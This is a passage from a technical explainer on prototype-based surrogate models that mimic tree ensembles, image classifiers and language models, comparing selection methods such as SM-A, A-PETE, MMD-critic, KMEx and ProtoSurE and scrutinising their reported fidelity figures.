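SM-A can leave a rare class without a prototype, because it picks the prototype with the largest gain regardless of class. Suppose f labels 990 of 1,000 examples "no" and 10 "yes". The first "yes" prototype can gain at most 10, because it can reduce each of ten distances by at most 1. If another "no" prototype reduces 500 distances by 0.05 each, it gains 25, so SM-A picks it first. A surrogate without a "yes" prototype never returns "yes", but its fidelity on these data is still 99%.

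One solution is to run the greedy search separately within each class and choose the same number of prototypes from each. Tan and colleagues call this version SM-U, and Karolczak and Stefanowski's G-KM appears to be the same procedure. Every class that f predicts on the training data then has prototypes, but a compact class gets as many as a varied one.

Such a division can be wasteful. In the digit experiment described earlier, Bien and Tibshirani's method kept 493 of the 1,194 zeros but only seven of the ones. The data determined this ratio, because the method adds prototypes to cover examples that the existing ones don't.

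Tan and colleagues' SM-WA keeps the competition between classes but weights them. For instance, if the builder divides each class's total distance by its number of examples, the first "yes" prototype above can gain as much as the first "no" prototype. But distances in the common class, where most inputs fall, then count for less, so overall fidelity may fall even as g gets better at reproducing f's rare label.

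### Choosing by agreement instead of coverage

Tan and colleagues also tested SG, a greedy method that instead adds, at each step, the example that most improves the nearest-prototype classifier's accuracy. The same search would presumably target fidelity if the builder scored each candidate by how often the resulting classifier agrees with f rather than with the true labels.

SM-A spreads its prototypes to cover each class, while SG can pick examples near the boundary even if they are far from the rest of their class. In the six-example case, prototypes at 2 and 5 reproduce all of f's labels but give a total distance of 1.0, compared with 0.6 for SM-A's first two picks. A short list from SG may therefore classify well, but the prototype behind a prediction may be an example that the ensemble treats quite differently from the input.

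SG also lacks SM-A's guarantee, because agreement doesn't have diminishing gains. Adding a prototype can even reduce agreement, as the third pick does in the six-example case when f changes its label at 4.5.

A search that counts agreement on a small scoring set can give the same score to prototype lists with different boundaries. Prototypes at 1 and 8, which put the boundary at 4.5, reproduce all six of f's labels, but so do prototypes at 0 and 5, which put it at 2.5.

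A builder who wants to match f can add more inputs to the scoring set, because f can label any input with almost no effort. Someone who wants to predict the truth would need true labels for those inputs, which may be expensive. Adding inputs at 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4 and 4.5 would show which list puts the boundary closer to f's. With many features, the extra inputs should resemble real ones, or the search will place prototypes in regions where no inputs occur.

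### How many prototypes to keep

SM-A needs a value for k. The simplest way to choose it is to run the algorithm once with a generous limit on k and measure fidelity on held-out data after each addition. One run is enough because the algorithm is greedy, so the first three prototypes it picks are the ones it would have returned for k = 3. Bien and Tibshirani give this natural ordering of the prototypes as one reason to prefer their own greedy algorithm to the alternative they tested, which solves a relaxed version of the problem and rounds the result.

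Karolczak and Stefanowski designed A-PETE to remove the need to choose k. It picks prototypes in the same way as SM-A and stops when the gain from one prototype to the next has almost stopped changing. Write Δ for the previous gain, Δ′ for the latest and α for a threshold. The rule is to stop when

$$\frac{|\Delta - \Delta'|}{\Delta'} < \alpha.$$

The previous gain counts as 0 at the first step, so the fraction is 1 and the search continues.

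The pseudocode in the paper does not work as printed. It calculates Δ′ as the new value of the objective minus the old one, which is never positive, so the fraction would be negative and the algorithm would stop after one prototype. Taking the gains as magnitudes corrects this. The last line of the loop also has its assignment reversed, overwriting the latest gain with the previous one. The previous gain would then remain 0, the fraction would stay at 1, and the search would never stop. Karolczak and Stefanowski also write that the algorithm stops when the relative change exceeds the threshold, which adds to the confusion. They report lists of 5 to 23 prototypes, so their program presumably used a working version of the rule.

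The corrected rule still tests whether successive gains are similar, not whether they are small.

| Prototypes on the list | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest gain | 2.8 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Relative change | 1 | 0.08 | 7.67 | 2 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.1, A-PETE stops after two prototypes because the gains of 2.8 and 2.6 are nearly equal, even though both are large. With the default threshold of 0.05, it continues until it has kept five of the six examples. The gains that stop it are small, but the gain before them was also small and did not stop it.

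A-PETE would be likely to stop early on data with several classes of similar size and spread. The first prototype in each class reduces the placeholder distance by roughly the same amount, so the first few gains are similar. With three identical classes, the second gain equals the first, and A-PETE stops before the third class has a prototype. Karolczak and Stefanowski lowered the threshold to 0.01 on two of their six data sets after the default gave poor results. A lower threshold makes an early stop less likely, but still possible.

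A more direct rule stops when the gain itself is small. *Efficient Data Representation by Selecting Prototypes with Importance Weights* (2017) describes two greedy methods, ProtoGreedy and ProtoDash, that stop either at a set number of prototypes or when the next one would improve their objective by less than a fixed amount. Applying a minimum gain of 0.2 to L in the six-example case would keep three prototypes. But total distance grows with the number of examples, so the builder has to adjust the minimum for each data set or divide L by the number of examples.

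The algorithm in the 2016 version of Tan and colleagues' paper adds prototypes until even the worst-covered example in each class has a proximity of at least ε to its prototype. It starts with one prototype per class. If any example in the class falls below ε, the algorithm splits the class in two around a pair of medoids, finds a prototype for each half, and repeats the check. With ε = 0, every example passes, so each class gets one prototype. On a diabetes data set with two classes, raising ε from 0 to 0.1 increased the number of prototypes from two to eight.

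With ε = 0.1, every training example shares a leaf with a prototype of its own class in at least a tenth of the trees. This prevents the ties at distance 1 described earlier, at least on the training data. But a single unusual example can force a split even if it represents almost none of the inputs that g will later receive.

### Adding feature importance

Two inputs can share many leaves even if f's predictions for them depend on different features. In *Alike Parts*, published in May 2026, Karolczak and Stefanowski add a term to the k-medoids objective to make the prototypes more diverse in the features behind their predictions:

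$$L_\beta(P) = \sum_{x} \min_{p \in P} \bigl( d(x, p) + \beta\, \text{fi}(x, p) \bigr), \qquad \text{fi}(x, p) = \sum_{l} \hat{\phi}_l(x)\, \hat{\phi}_l(p).$$

Here φ̂ₗ(x) measures how much feature l contributed to f's prediction for x. The raw scores come from an importance method such as Tree SHAP, which divides a tree ensemble's prediction among the features. In one version, the builder squares the scores and divides each square by the sum of the squares, so that the results add up to 1. The product in the formula is one of three similarity measures that Karolczak and Stefanowski tried. The constant β controls the weight of feature importance relative to distance, and β = 0 gives the ordinary objective.

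The sum fi is large if the same features matter for both x and p. Suppose income accounts for 90% of the importance for an applicant x and age for 10%. Prototype A has the same split, so fi = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Prototype B has the opposite split, so fi = 0.18. If A is at distance 0.3 and B at 0.6, the ordinary objective matches x with A. With β = 0.5, adding βfi to the distance gives 0.71 for A and 0.69 for B, so the new objective matches x with B, which is farther away and depends mainly on age.

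This is a strange result for a method that also aims to show people which important features an input shares with its prototype. Karolczak and Stefanowski describe the term as a penalty on repeated use of the same features, which is consistent with its sign. But the sum compares examples only with prototypes, not prototypes with each other, so any gain in diversity among the prototypes is indirect.

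In *This part looks alike this*, an earlier version of the work, Karolczak and Stefanowski (2025) report that the similarity in importance between inputs and their prototypes tended to rise with β, although minimizing the printed objective should lower it. This may be because the program subtracted the β term, but greedy selection can also have side effects that are not apparent from the formula.

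The surrogate g classifies an input by tree distance alone, without the new term, so the applicant above would still get A's label if both prototypes were on the list. The selection step therefore optimizes a match that the prediction step does not use. Fidelity rose on some data sets and fell on others when Karolczak and Stefanowski added the term.

The combined cost can reach 1 + β, but a placeholder at distance 1 has a cost of only 1. Unless the builder raises the placeholders' cost, a real prototype gets no credit for an example on which its own cost exceeds 1.

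### Covering examples with balls

The k-medoids objective ignores how close a prototype is to examples of other classes, a weakness that better optimization cannot remove. Bien and Tibshirani tested this on simulated points from three overlapping classes. Choosing prototypes for each class separately with k-medoids gave an erratic boundary, while their own method recovered the shape of the best possible boundary.

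Their method draws a ball of radius ε around each candidate. A prototype covers every example inside its ball. The method then looks for the list that minimizes the sum of three costs:

- 1 for every example that no prototype of its own class covers,
- 1 for every time a prototype covers an example of another class,
- λ for every prototype on the list.

This is a version of the set-cover problem, in which the aim is to cover all the points with as few sets as possible. Here, however, the method may leave an example uncovered if covering it would take in too many examples of other classes. The greedy algorithm adds the candidate with the largest net benefit, which is the number of newly covered examples of its own class minus the number of examples of other classes in its ball, minus λ. It stops when no candidate has a positive net benefit, so the builder does not have to set k.

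With a radius of 0.35 in the six-example case, balls around 1 and 8 cover every example without error, so two prototypes are enough. Balls around 0 and 8 do equally well, because it doesn't matter where in a ball an example lies. The boundary is at 4.5 with the first pair and at 4 with the second. If the radius is 0.25, the ball around 8 no longer reaches 5, and the example at 5 becomes a third prototype.

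The list of prototypes can become very long. Bien and Tibshirani usually set λ, the penalty for adding a prototype, to one divided by the number of examples, so an isolated example is worth adding even if it covers only itself. On the digit images, the first prototype was a 1 that covered 986 images of 1s, including itself, and four images of other digits. After the first 458 prototypes, each of the remaining 2,914 covered only one new image. A λ above 1 would have excluded those 2,914, but test error continued to fall as λ decreased, so a builder who tunes for accuracy has a reason to keep them.

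Tan and colleagues had the same problem when they applied the method to the diabetes data. The method kept 456 of the 461 training examples with forest distance and all of them with Euclidean distance. A list that long is useless as a summary of f, so anyone who wants a readable surrogate from set cover has to consider the number of prototypes when setting λ or the radius.

### Matching the distribution of the data

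A third approach tries to make the prototypes resemble the data set as a whole. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, introduced MMD-critic, named after the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. For n examples xⱼ and a list P of prototypes, it looks for the list that maximizes

$$F(P) = \frac{2}{|P|\, n} \sum_{p \in P} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \kappa(p, x_j) - \frac{1}{|P|^2} \sum_{p \in P} \sum_{q \in P} \kappa(p, q),$$

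where κ is a kernel, a function that gives high values to similar inputs. The first term rewards prototypes that are similar to many examples. The second penalizes prototypes for being similar to each other.

MMD-critic also uses a greedy search. A guarantee like SM-A's requires the kernel's values for different inputs to be small enough. DEEL's *MMDCritic*, a documentation page for the explanation library Xplique, recommends the Gaussian kernel, which meets this condition. Random forest proximity is also a kernel, because it is proportional to the inner product of the leaf vectors described earlier. A builder could therefore try it, but would have to check that it meets the condition for the forest in question.

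Matching a distribution does not suit the nearest-prototype rule well. Suppose 90 examples are identical and the other ten are identical to each other but completely unlike the first group. With ten prototypes, F is highest when nine come from the large group and one from the small group, the same proportions as in the data. For g, eight of the nine are redundant, because copies of a prototype do not change any cell. The k-medoids objective reaches its minimum with one prototype from each group. ProtoDash avoids the repetition by giving the prototypes weights, here 0.9 and 0.1, but the nearest-prototype rule does not use the weights.

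Kim and colleagues' second idea may be more useful for a surrogate. They argue that prototypes alone rarely convey a complex data set, so MMD-critic also selects *criticisms*, examples from regions that the prototypes represent poorly. It picks the examples whose average similarity to the data differs most from their average similarity to the prototypes. For a surrogate, a similar set would contain inputs on which g and f disagree. Adding some of them to P, with f's labels, might correct the errors, although each new prototype also becomes the nearest one for some inputs previously assigned to its neighbours.

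### Real or synthetic prototypes

The methods so far all choose prototypes from real examples, but others construct prototypes that need not match any example. According to Bien and Tibshirani, the most widely used of these is probably learning vector quantization (LVQ), which starts with a set of labelled prototypes and adjusts their positions. In its basic form, the algorithm takes one training example at a time and finds the nearest prototype. It moves that prototype a small step towards the example if their labels match and away from it if they differ.

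Suppose the prototypes are at 1 for class A and 8 for class B, and each step moves the nearest prototype by a tenth of its distance from the example. The example at 5 is nearer to 8, and f labels it B, so the prototype moves towards it, from 8 to 7.7, and the boundary moves from 4.5 to 4.35. If f had labelled the example A, the prototype would have moved away to 8.3 and the boundary to 4.65. As with k-medoids, the process moves g towards f only if the builder uses f's labels.

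Using synthetic prototypes can improve fidelity for a given number of prototypes. If f changes its label at 3.7, no pair of the six real examples puts the boundary exactly there. The best pair, 2 and 5, puts it at 3.5. Synthetic prototypes at 2.4 and 5 put it at 3.7 and match f exactly.

A person has to be able to read the prototype. Bien and Tibshirani compared their selected digit images with the averages produced by k-means, another method that constructs its prototypes. The selected images were sharper and more varied because each showed one person's handwriting instead of a blend of many. They also note that if each item in a data set were an English word, a combination of hundreds of words would mean very little.

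Breiman's own prototypes for random forests have this problem. *RFX-Fuse* (2026) quotes his and Adele Cutler's definition. For each class, they find the case with the most members of that class among its k nearest neighbours, measured by forest proximity. The prototype consists of the median of each feature among those class members, and the quartiles show how stable it is. To find a second prototype, they repeat the search without the cases already used.

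Taking the median of each feature separately can produce an impossible case. If the neighbours are a nurse, a teacher and a lawyer, and each job has its own 0-or-1 column, the median of every column is 0, so the prototype has no job. Anyone who uses such a point in a surrogate also has to run f on it, because f may not give it the label of the class it came from.

Tree distance makes LVQ harder to apply. A synthetic point reaches a leaf in every tree, so its distance to any input is well defined. However, that distance jumps when the point crosses a threshold in some tree and is otherwise constant, so a small step usually doesn't change it. Bien and Tibshirani mention versions of LVQ for other distances, but these versions require a differentiable distance, and tree distance is not differentiable.

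Bien and Tibshirani also suggest adding unlabelled real examples to the pool of candidates as a compromise. In their setting this helps when labels are expensive, and it is easier for a surrogate because f supplies the labels. A hospital that trained f on 5,000 patient records could choose prototypes from 100,000 unlabelled ones, and every prototype would still be a real patient. The larger pool would contain more pairs of examples on either side of f's boundary, so real prototypes could come closer to the precision of synthetic ones. Selection takes more computation as the number of candidate-record pairs grows, so the builder would have to limit the number of candidates or compare them with only a sample of the records.

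## Surrogates for neural networks and language models

A builder can compare inputs to a neural network by the internal vectors the network computes for them. Tree distance does not work here because a neural network has no leaves. In one design, the builder keeps the layers that compute the vectors and replaces only the final step with a nearest-prototype rule. In another, the builder uses only the network's labels and trains a separate prototype model to reproduce them. The second design suits language models that outsiders can query but not inspect.

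### Distance in latent space

An image classifier usually has two parts. The encoder is a long series of layers that turns the pixels into a vector z, often a list of several hundred numbers. The final layer turns z into one score per class,

$$s_c(z) = w_c \cdot z + b_c,$$

where w_c is a list of weights and b_c is a constant. The classifier f returns the class with the highest score. The space of possible vectors z is the latent space.

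Pixel distance is a poor measure of whether two images show the same thing. Shifting a photograph of a bird sideways by a few pixels changes many pixel values, even though the image still shows the same bird. Latent distance, the Euclidean distance between two vectors z, usually suits a surrogate better, because training adjusts the encoder until a simple final layer can separate the classes. Images with the same label therefore tend to lie on the same side of a flat boundary.

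Euclidean distance still counts every number in z equally, although the final layer gives them different weights. Suppose z has two numbers, and f returns "yes" when 10z₁ is above 6, whatever the value of z₂. An input at (0.8, 5) gets "yes". Prototype A, at (0.9, 1), is labeled "yes", and prototype B, at (0.4, 5), is labeled "no". The input's latent distance is about 4 to A and 0.4 to B, so g returns B's label, "no".

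### Twin systems

Researchers worked on this weighting problem long before they used prototypes to replace part of a network. According to *How Case Based Reasoning Explained Neural Networks* (2019), a group at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology began comparing solutions around 1999. The group extracted a weight for each input feature from a small neural network and used the weights to retrieve past cases that matched the network's prediction. It also distinguished global weights, which are the same for every input, from local weights, which change with the input. *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (2019) mentions a review that found 21 earlier systems of this kind. In one of them, Nugent and Cunningham obtained local weights by fitting a linear model to data around the input.

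Mark Keane and Eoin Kenny gave the name "twin system" to a neural network paired with a nearest-neighbour model that searches the same data set. The network makes the predictions, and the nearest-neighbour model supplies cases to explain them. In *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks Using Case-Based Reasoning* (2019), Kenny and Keane compared several weighting methods by how well the retrieved cases matched the network's predictions. Their own method, COLE, did best. They tested the methods on multilayer perceptrons, an older and simpler type of network, and on convolutional networks, which are common for images.

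COLE compares *contributions*, the amounts that each number in the latent vector adds to the predicted class's score. It computes each contribution by multiplying the number by its weight in the final layer for that class. In the example above, the contributions are (8, 0) for the input, (9, 0) for A and (4, 0) for B. The input is now at distance 1 from A and 4 from B, so the nearest case, A, has the right label.

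Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR*, argue that contributions help the nearest-neighbour model mimic the network, and they take this as evidence that the model has captured how the network decides. But when there are several classes, choosing which class's weights to use requires first running the network on the new input. This makes the model's task easier than that of a surrogate that has to predict the network's output. A twin system also searches the whole training set, so it does not provide a short list of examples that a person could read.

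### KMEx

Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2024), in *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training*, let the prototypes make the prediction. Their method, KMEx (short for K-Means Explainer), starts from a trained network and changes only its final layer:

1. Run the training images through the encoder and record their latent vectors.
2. Within each class, group the vectors with k-means, an algorithm that places a chosen number of centres and moves them until each is the average of the vectors closest to it.
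3. Store the centres as prototypes, each with the label of its class.
4. Discard the final layer and give every new image the label of the nearest centre.

The encoder's weights stay fixed, so the network needs no retraining. Gautam and colleagues used five prototypes per class on most data sets, or 50 for a task with ten classes. Every prototype was the nearest one in its class for at least some training images. In ProtoPNet, which learns its prototypes during training, 61% of the prototypes for handwritten digits were not the nearest in their class for any training image.

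A KMEx prototype is an average of vectors, so generally no image matches it exactly. Gautam and colleagues show people the training image whose vector is nearest to the prototype. This image is an approximation, because g's label depends on the distance to the average, not to the displayed image.

KMEx also groups the training images by their true labels, although a surrogate should group them by f's predictions. The difference is small when f classifies almost all of its training images correctly. *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs* (Boubekki and Clemmensen, 2026) reports a network that classified 95.6% of its training images correctly on STL-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles. Grouping by that network's predictions would move the other 4.4% to a different class. It would also guarantee that f agrees with every prototype's label. The final layer assigns each class a convex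 region of latent space, so if f labels several vectors "dog", it also labels their average "dog".

### How closely KMEx matches the original

Gautam and colleagues tested KMEx on seven image data sets, using ResNet34, a 34-layer network whose latent vectors have 512 numbers. They compared the two models' accuracies but did not count how often the models gave the same label. As shown earlier, accuracies a and b only limit this agreement to between a + b − 1 and 1 − |a − b|.

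| Data set | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy with KMEx | Possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.4% | 99.4% | 98.8–100% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 92.4% | 92.3% | 84.7–99.9% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 92.6% | 92.4% | 85.0–99.8% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 85.6% | 85.3% | 70.9–99.7% |
| STL-10 (larger photographs) | 91.8% | 91.9% | 83.7–99.9% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 86.5% | 86.6% | 73.1–99.9% |
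| CelebA (faces, two classes) | 98.5% | 98.3% | 96.8–99.8% |

The largest gap in accuracy is 0.3 percentage points, and Gautam and colleagues conclude that KMEx performs on a par with the original. For digits and faces, the accuracy results also establish high fidelity. For CIFAR-10, they are consistent with the models disagreeing on anywhere from one image in 300 to more than one in four. The disagreement is probably near the low end of that range, because both models start from the same latent vector and are likely to make many of the same mistakes. Measuring it would take very little work, since both models have already labelled the same test images.

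Replacing the final layer reduces accuracy only slightly because the nearest-prototype rule, with one prototype p_c per class, is itself a linear final layer. As in the earlier algebra for the cells, the ‖z‖² terms cancel when distances are compared, leaving weights 2p_c and constant −‖p_c‖². KMEx therefore replaces one linear layer with another, or with a slightly more flexible rule if each class has several prototypes.

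Conversely, a linear final layer can be converted into prototypes. With two classes, any two prototypes that mirror each other across the layer's boundary, each on its own class's side, reproduce f exactly. With more classes, the prototypes can be set to p_c = w_c/2 + v, where the shift v is the same for all classes and chosen to make ‖p_c‖² + b_c equal across them. Such a v exists whenever the weight vectors are linearly independent, as ten vectors in 512 dimensions almost always are. The resulting surrogate has one prototype per class and a fidelity of 100%.

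These prototypes can lie far from any real image's vector, so they may not represent anything a person would recognize. Boubekki and Clemmensen found a similar problem when they used the weight vectors w_c as prototypes. They measured the cosine of the angle between each prototype and the vectors of its own class's images, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. The average was about 0.5 for the weight vectors and between 0.79 and 0.93 for KMEx with one prototype per class. KMEx's prototypes resemble the data more closely, but KMEx does not match the classifier exactly.

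### Later versions

Boubekki and Clemmensen repeated the comparison on CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. The network was right on 79.1% of test images and KMEx on 78.6%, so the two models could agree on anywhere from 57.7% to 99.5% of the images.

Boubekki and Clemmensen also tried to explain more of the network by matching parts of an image to prototypes. The encoder's last block produces a coarse grid of vectors, one for each region of the image. Their B4 model assigns each region to its nearest prototype and returns the class that most regions vote for. Its accuracy on the birds was 75.2%. Another version, B234, adds vectors from two earlier blocks, which gives more detailed maps of the image but reduced accuracy to 52.8%. In their abstract, they describe the loss of performance as slight, but on this data set B234 was 26.3 points less accurate than the network, so the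 two agree on at most 73.7% of images.

Training the prototypes does not necessarily give a closer match. *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks* (2026) describes a prototype layer that learns to classify land use in satellite images from the vectors of a trained encoder. With the encoder frozen, its accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 94.5% for a standard network, so the two could agree on at most 92.5% of images. Training the encoder as well raised the accuracy to 91.7%, but this changes the original model's latent space, so the prototypes then describe a different network.

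In *EPIC*, Borycki and Tabor (2025) leave the trained classifier unmodified and use prototypes only to explain its predictions, so there is no surrogate whose fidelity could be measured.

### The encoder stays opaque

In a KMEx model, a person can fully follow the last step, which gives the image the label of the prototype nearest to its vector. But the model provides no readable explanation of why the encoder put the vector there. The encoder's layers perform nearly all the computation, and they are as hard to follow as they were in the original network.

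Gautam and colleagues argue that the nearest-prototype step makes the model transparent, because a person can trace each prototype's influence on the prediction. They acknowledge that the resulting model differs from the original. Boubekki and Clemmensen go further and suggest that convolutional networks are not inherently black boxes, because their existing operations can be reinterpreted as comparisons with prototypes. Their algebra supports this for the final layer. Grouping the outputs of earlier layers shows which image regions the network represents similarly, but not how the layers compute those outputs.

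Sharing the encoder does keep the surrogate close to f in which pixels most influence its output. Gautam and colleagues made heat maps of these pixels for each model and measured how far the maps differed from those of the original network. On the digits, the divergence was 0.13 for KMEx and at least 0.65 for three models trained with their own prototypes. As they point out, this is largely because most of the calculation behind the maps takes place in the shared encoder.

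### Distilling a language model into prototypes

A company that sells access to a language model may hide the model's internal vectors, which prevents customers from reusing its encoder. Customers can still train another model on its answers, a procedure called distillation. Wei and colleagues introduced a surrogate of this kind, ProtoSurE, in a preprint, and *Making Sense of LLM Decisions* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2026) presents a revised version.

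Wei and colleagues first collected labels by giving each language model a text and a short instruction, such as to answer A for a positive review and B for a negative one, and recording its answer. They collected 2,000 labelled texts for each combination of model and data set. ProtoSurE learns from these answers and does not need the true labels.

It then processes a text as follows:

1. It splits the text into sentences at full stops, exclamation marks and question marks.
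2. A separate, pretrained text encoder turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector. ProtoSurE combines these into one vector per sentence, giving somewhat more weight to tokens that mattered to the language model.
3. It computes the cosine similarity between each sentence vector and every prototype.
4. A linear layer multiplies the similarities by learned weights and adds them up to give each sentence a score for each class. The class with the highest total over all sentences is the prediction.

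The information about which tokens mattered comes from an attribution method, which assigns each token a share of the responsibility for the language model's answer. Wei and colleagues used one that traces gradients through the model's attention layers. This method requires access to the model's internals, so it can't be used on a closed model. Other attribution methods need only the model's outputs.

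Including the attributions raised agreement by only 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points on average, depending on the language model, probably because the formulas give them little influence on the token weights. The attributions in a sentence add up to 1, so they average 0.05 in a sentence of 20 tokens. Adding 0.05 to a token's attention score raises its weight by about 5% relative to a token with no attribution. A later step then evens out the weights, so that no token can count more than about 2.7 times as much as another.

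The prototypes start as the centres of k-means groups of training sentences, and training then adjusts them. ProtoSurE shows people each prototype as the training sentence most similar to it. In Wei and colleagues' example, the sentence "The staff were incredibly helpful" has a similarity of 0.88 to a prototype about service. That prototype has a weight of 0.80 for the positive class, so it adds 0.70 to the positive score.

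ProtoSurE is a prototype surrogate that scores each class by a weighted sum of similarities to the prototypes, so its label can differ from that of the nearest prototype. Suppose a sentence has a similarity of 0.9 to one positive prototype and 0.6 to each of two negative ones. Each prototype has a weight of 0.5 for its own class and 0 for the other. The positive score is then 0.45 and the negative score is 0.6, so ProtoSurE labels the sentence negative. Showing a reader only the nearest prototype, which is positive, would give the wrong explanation.

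### The training objective

ProtoSurE's training minimizes a loss with three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{label}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{proto}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{diversity}}.$$

The label loss is the cross-entropy between the language model's labels and ProtoSurE's predictions. It is small when ProtoSurE gives a high probability to the label the language model chose, so minimizing it brings the surrogate closer to f.

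The prototype loss is the negative average similarity between each prototype and its closest training sentence. Minimizing it keeps every prototype close to at least one real sentence, so the displayed sentence fairly represents the vector.

The diversity loss is meant to stop prototypes from duplicating each other, and it is the average size of the dot product between pairs of them. Under the printed formula, training can reduce this loss by shortening all the prototypes, unless the program fixes their length. Shortening them would not make them more diverse or change the predictions, because cosine similarity depends only on the vectors' direction.

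There is a further complication in reading the weights. Cosine similarity and the linear layer are both sums, so the whole calculation for a class collapses into a single comparison:

$$\sum_k W_{ck} \cos(h, p_k) = \Bigl(\sum_k W_{ck} \frac{p_k}{\|p_k\|}\Bigr) \cdot \frac{h}{\|h\|},$$

where h is the sentence vector and W_{ck} is the weight of prototype k for class c. Only the combined direction in brackets affects the label. If there are more prototypes than numbers in the vector, many different sets of weights produce the same direction, and therefore the same prediction for every text. Each set would credit different prototypes. Wei and colleagues tried up to 4,000 prototypes in the published version, while widely used text encoders produce vectors of about 1,000 numbers or fewer.

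### How often ProtoSurE agrees with the language model

The preprint reports agreement for four language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on four data sets. In two of them, the models labelled film reviews (IMDB) and hotel reviews as positive or negative. The other two, encyclopedia entries (DBPedia) and complaints to financial firms (Consumer Complaint), have four topics each.

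| Language model | IMDB | Hotel | DBPedia | Consumer Complaint | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.5% | 98.4% | 91.0% | 83.2% | 91.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 90.7% | 70.2% | 80.1% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | 98.6% | 94.7% | 87.0% | 94.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.7% | 98.7% | 87.0% | 84.4% | 91.2% |

The average over all 16 combinations is 89.58%, or 89.6% in the text of the published version. That version's main table omits Mistral-7B and lists an average of 87.4%, but its twelve values average 89.0%.

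Wei and colleagues also compared five text encoders, and some of these figures are harder to reconcile with their main results. For Llama-3.1-8B, agreement ranged from 97.0% to 99.1% on hotel reviews and from 84.4% to 86.3% on complaints, but the main result for complaints is 83.2%. For Llama-3.2-3B on complaints, the five encoders gave between 85.9% and 88.1%, but the main result is 80.1%. Differences of a few points between individual entries therefore mean little.

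The differences between data sets are larger and more consistent. Agreement is highest on hotel reviews for all four models. Hotel reviewers often give their verdict in several sentences, which suits a method that adds up sentence scores. A complaint about a debt on a credit card could reasonably belong to either of two categories, and the surrogate must predict which one the language model would assign.

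The low figure for Llama-3.2-3B on DBPedia may have more to do with the language model than with ProtoSurE. The task is to tell people, animals, buildings and natural places apart, and ProtoSurE's agreement with each of the other three models was at least 87%. If the smallest model's labels were often erratic, they would be hard for any surrogate to reproduce.

A surrogate can also agree closely with f on easy texts without learning anything specific to f. If a language model labels nearly every hotel review correctly, a good sentiment classifier trained on the true labels would agree with it almost as often. Comparing ProtoSurE with such a classifier, especially on the texts that the language model gets wrong, would show how much ProtoSurE has learned about that model.

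ProtoSurE needs few examples. With 128 labelled hotel reviews, its agreement with Llama-3.1-8B was 96.5% in the published paper and 95.0% in the preprint; with 1,024 reviews, it was 98.4%. On the same data, agreement rose only modestly with the number of prototypes, from 96.7% with 10 to 98.0% with 40 and 98.2% with 100.

### Testing the reasons as well as the labels

Two models can give the same label for different reasons. Suppose a review praises both the room and the staff, and the language model's label depends on the staff while ProtoSurE's depends on the room. Both return "positive", so the review counts as an agreement, but ProtoSurE's explanation of the language model is wrong.

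Deletion tests can detect this. The researcher deletes the sentences that are most important in the surrogate and runs the language model itself on the remaining text. If those sentences are also important to the language model's prediction, the model should become less confident or change its label.

Wei and colleagues compared ProtoSurE with four attribution methods, using six tests based on deleting or restoring sentences. The four methods score individual tokens, so Wei and colleagues averaged the token scores within each sentence. The table gives averages over the twelve combinations in the published version.

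| Test | Better if | ProtoSurE | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in confidence after deleting important sentences | higher | 0.175 | 0.138 |
| Fall in confidence when keeping only important sentences | lower | 0.130 | 0.151 |
| Share of sentences to delete before the label changes | lower | 0.700 | 0.722 |
| Share of texts whose label changes after one deletion | higher | 0.165 | 0.132 |
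| Correlation between importance and effect of deletion | higher | 0.100 | 0.092 |
| Correlation when adding sentences back in order | higher | 0.335 | 0.327 |

The first ProtoSurE figure is the average of the published values, though the paper prints that average as 0.192. The paper's formulas for the first two tests subtract the fall in confidence from 1, which would make a large fall look bad in the first test. The reported values make sense only without that subtraction.

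ProtoSurE comes first on every test, but some of the margins are tiny and the absolute scores are low. Deleting the sentence it ranks highest changes the language model's label in only about one text in six, partly because reviews are repetitive and the remaining sentences often support the same label. Repetition less convincingly explains why the correlation between a sentence's rank and the effect of deleting it is only 0.1. ProtoSurE's ranking is therefore a poor guide to which sentences most affect the language model's label, even though the two models agree on about nine labels in ten.

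ProtoSurE receives token attributions from the language model during training, but Wei and colleagues did not test that attribution method on its own. Some of ProtoSurE's advantage could therefore come from the attributions rather than the prototypes.

### Why the results do not carry over to the largest models

All the agreement figures come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the largest current ones. The published version adds GPT-4o-mini, a closed model from OpenAI, but only for hotel reviews and only with the deletion tests. ProtoSurE again scored better than the methods it was compared with. However, deleting the sentences it ranked most important reduced GPT-4o-mini's confidence by an average of only 0.005. The correlation between importance and the effect of deletion was −0.24, which means that deleting sentences ProtoSurE ranked as more important tended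 to have less effect.

Agreement could rise or fall as models get larger. A larger model may label simple reviews more consistently, which would make it easier to copy. On the hotel reviews, agreement was about eight points higher for the three larger models than for the smallest one. But people use the largest models for tasks that require combining information from many parts of a text, and ProtoSurE's design limits what it can reproduce on those tasks.

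ProtoSurE ignores the order of sentences, a limitation Wei and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a review might read "I stayed in March. I stayed again in June. The first visit was wonderful. The second was dreadful. I would go back to the way it was on the earlier date." A language model can work out which month the guest preferred. ProtoSurE scores each sentence separately and adds up the results, so swapping "March" and "June" would not change its label if the sentence scores stayed almost the same.

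The tests also cover only English texts and tasks with two or four labels. A model that writes a long answer or carries out a task in several steps does not return a label from a fixed set, so a builder would first have to reduce its output to one, such as whether it refuses a request. The surrogate could then at best reproduce that label, not the rest of the answer.

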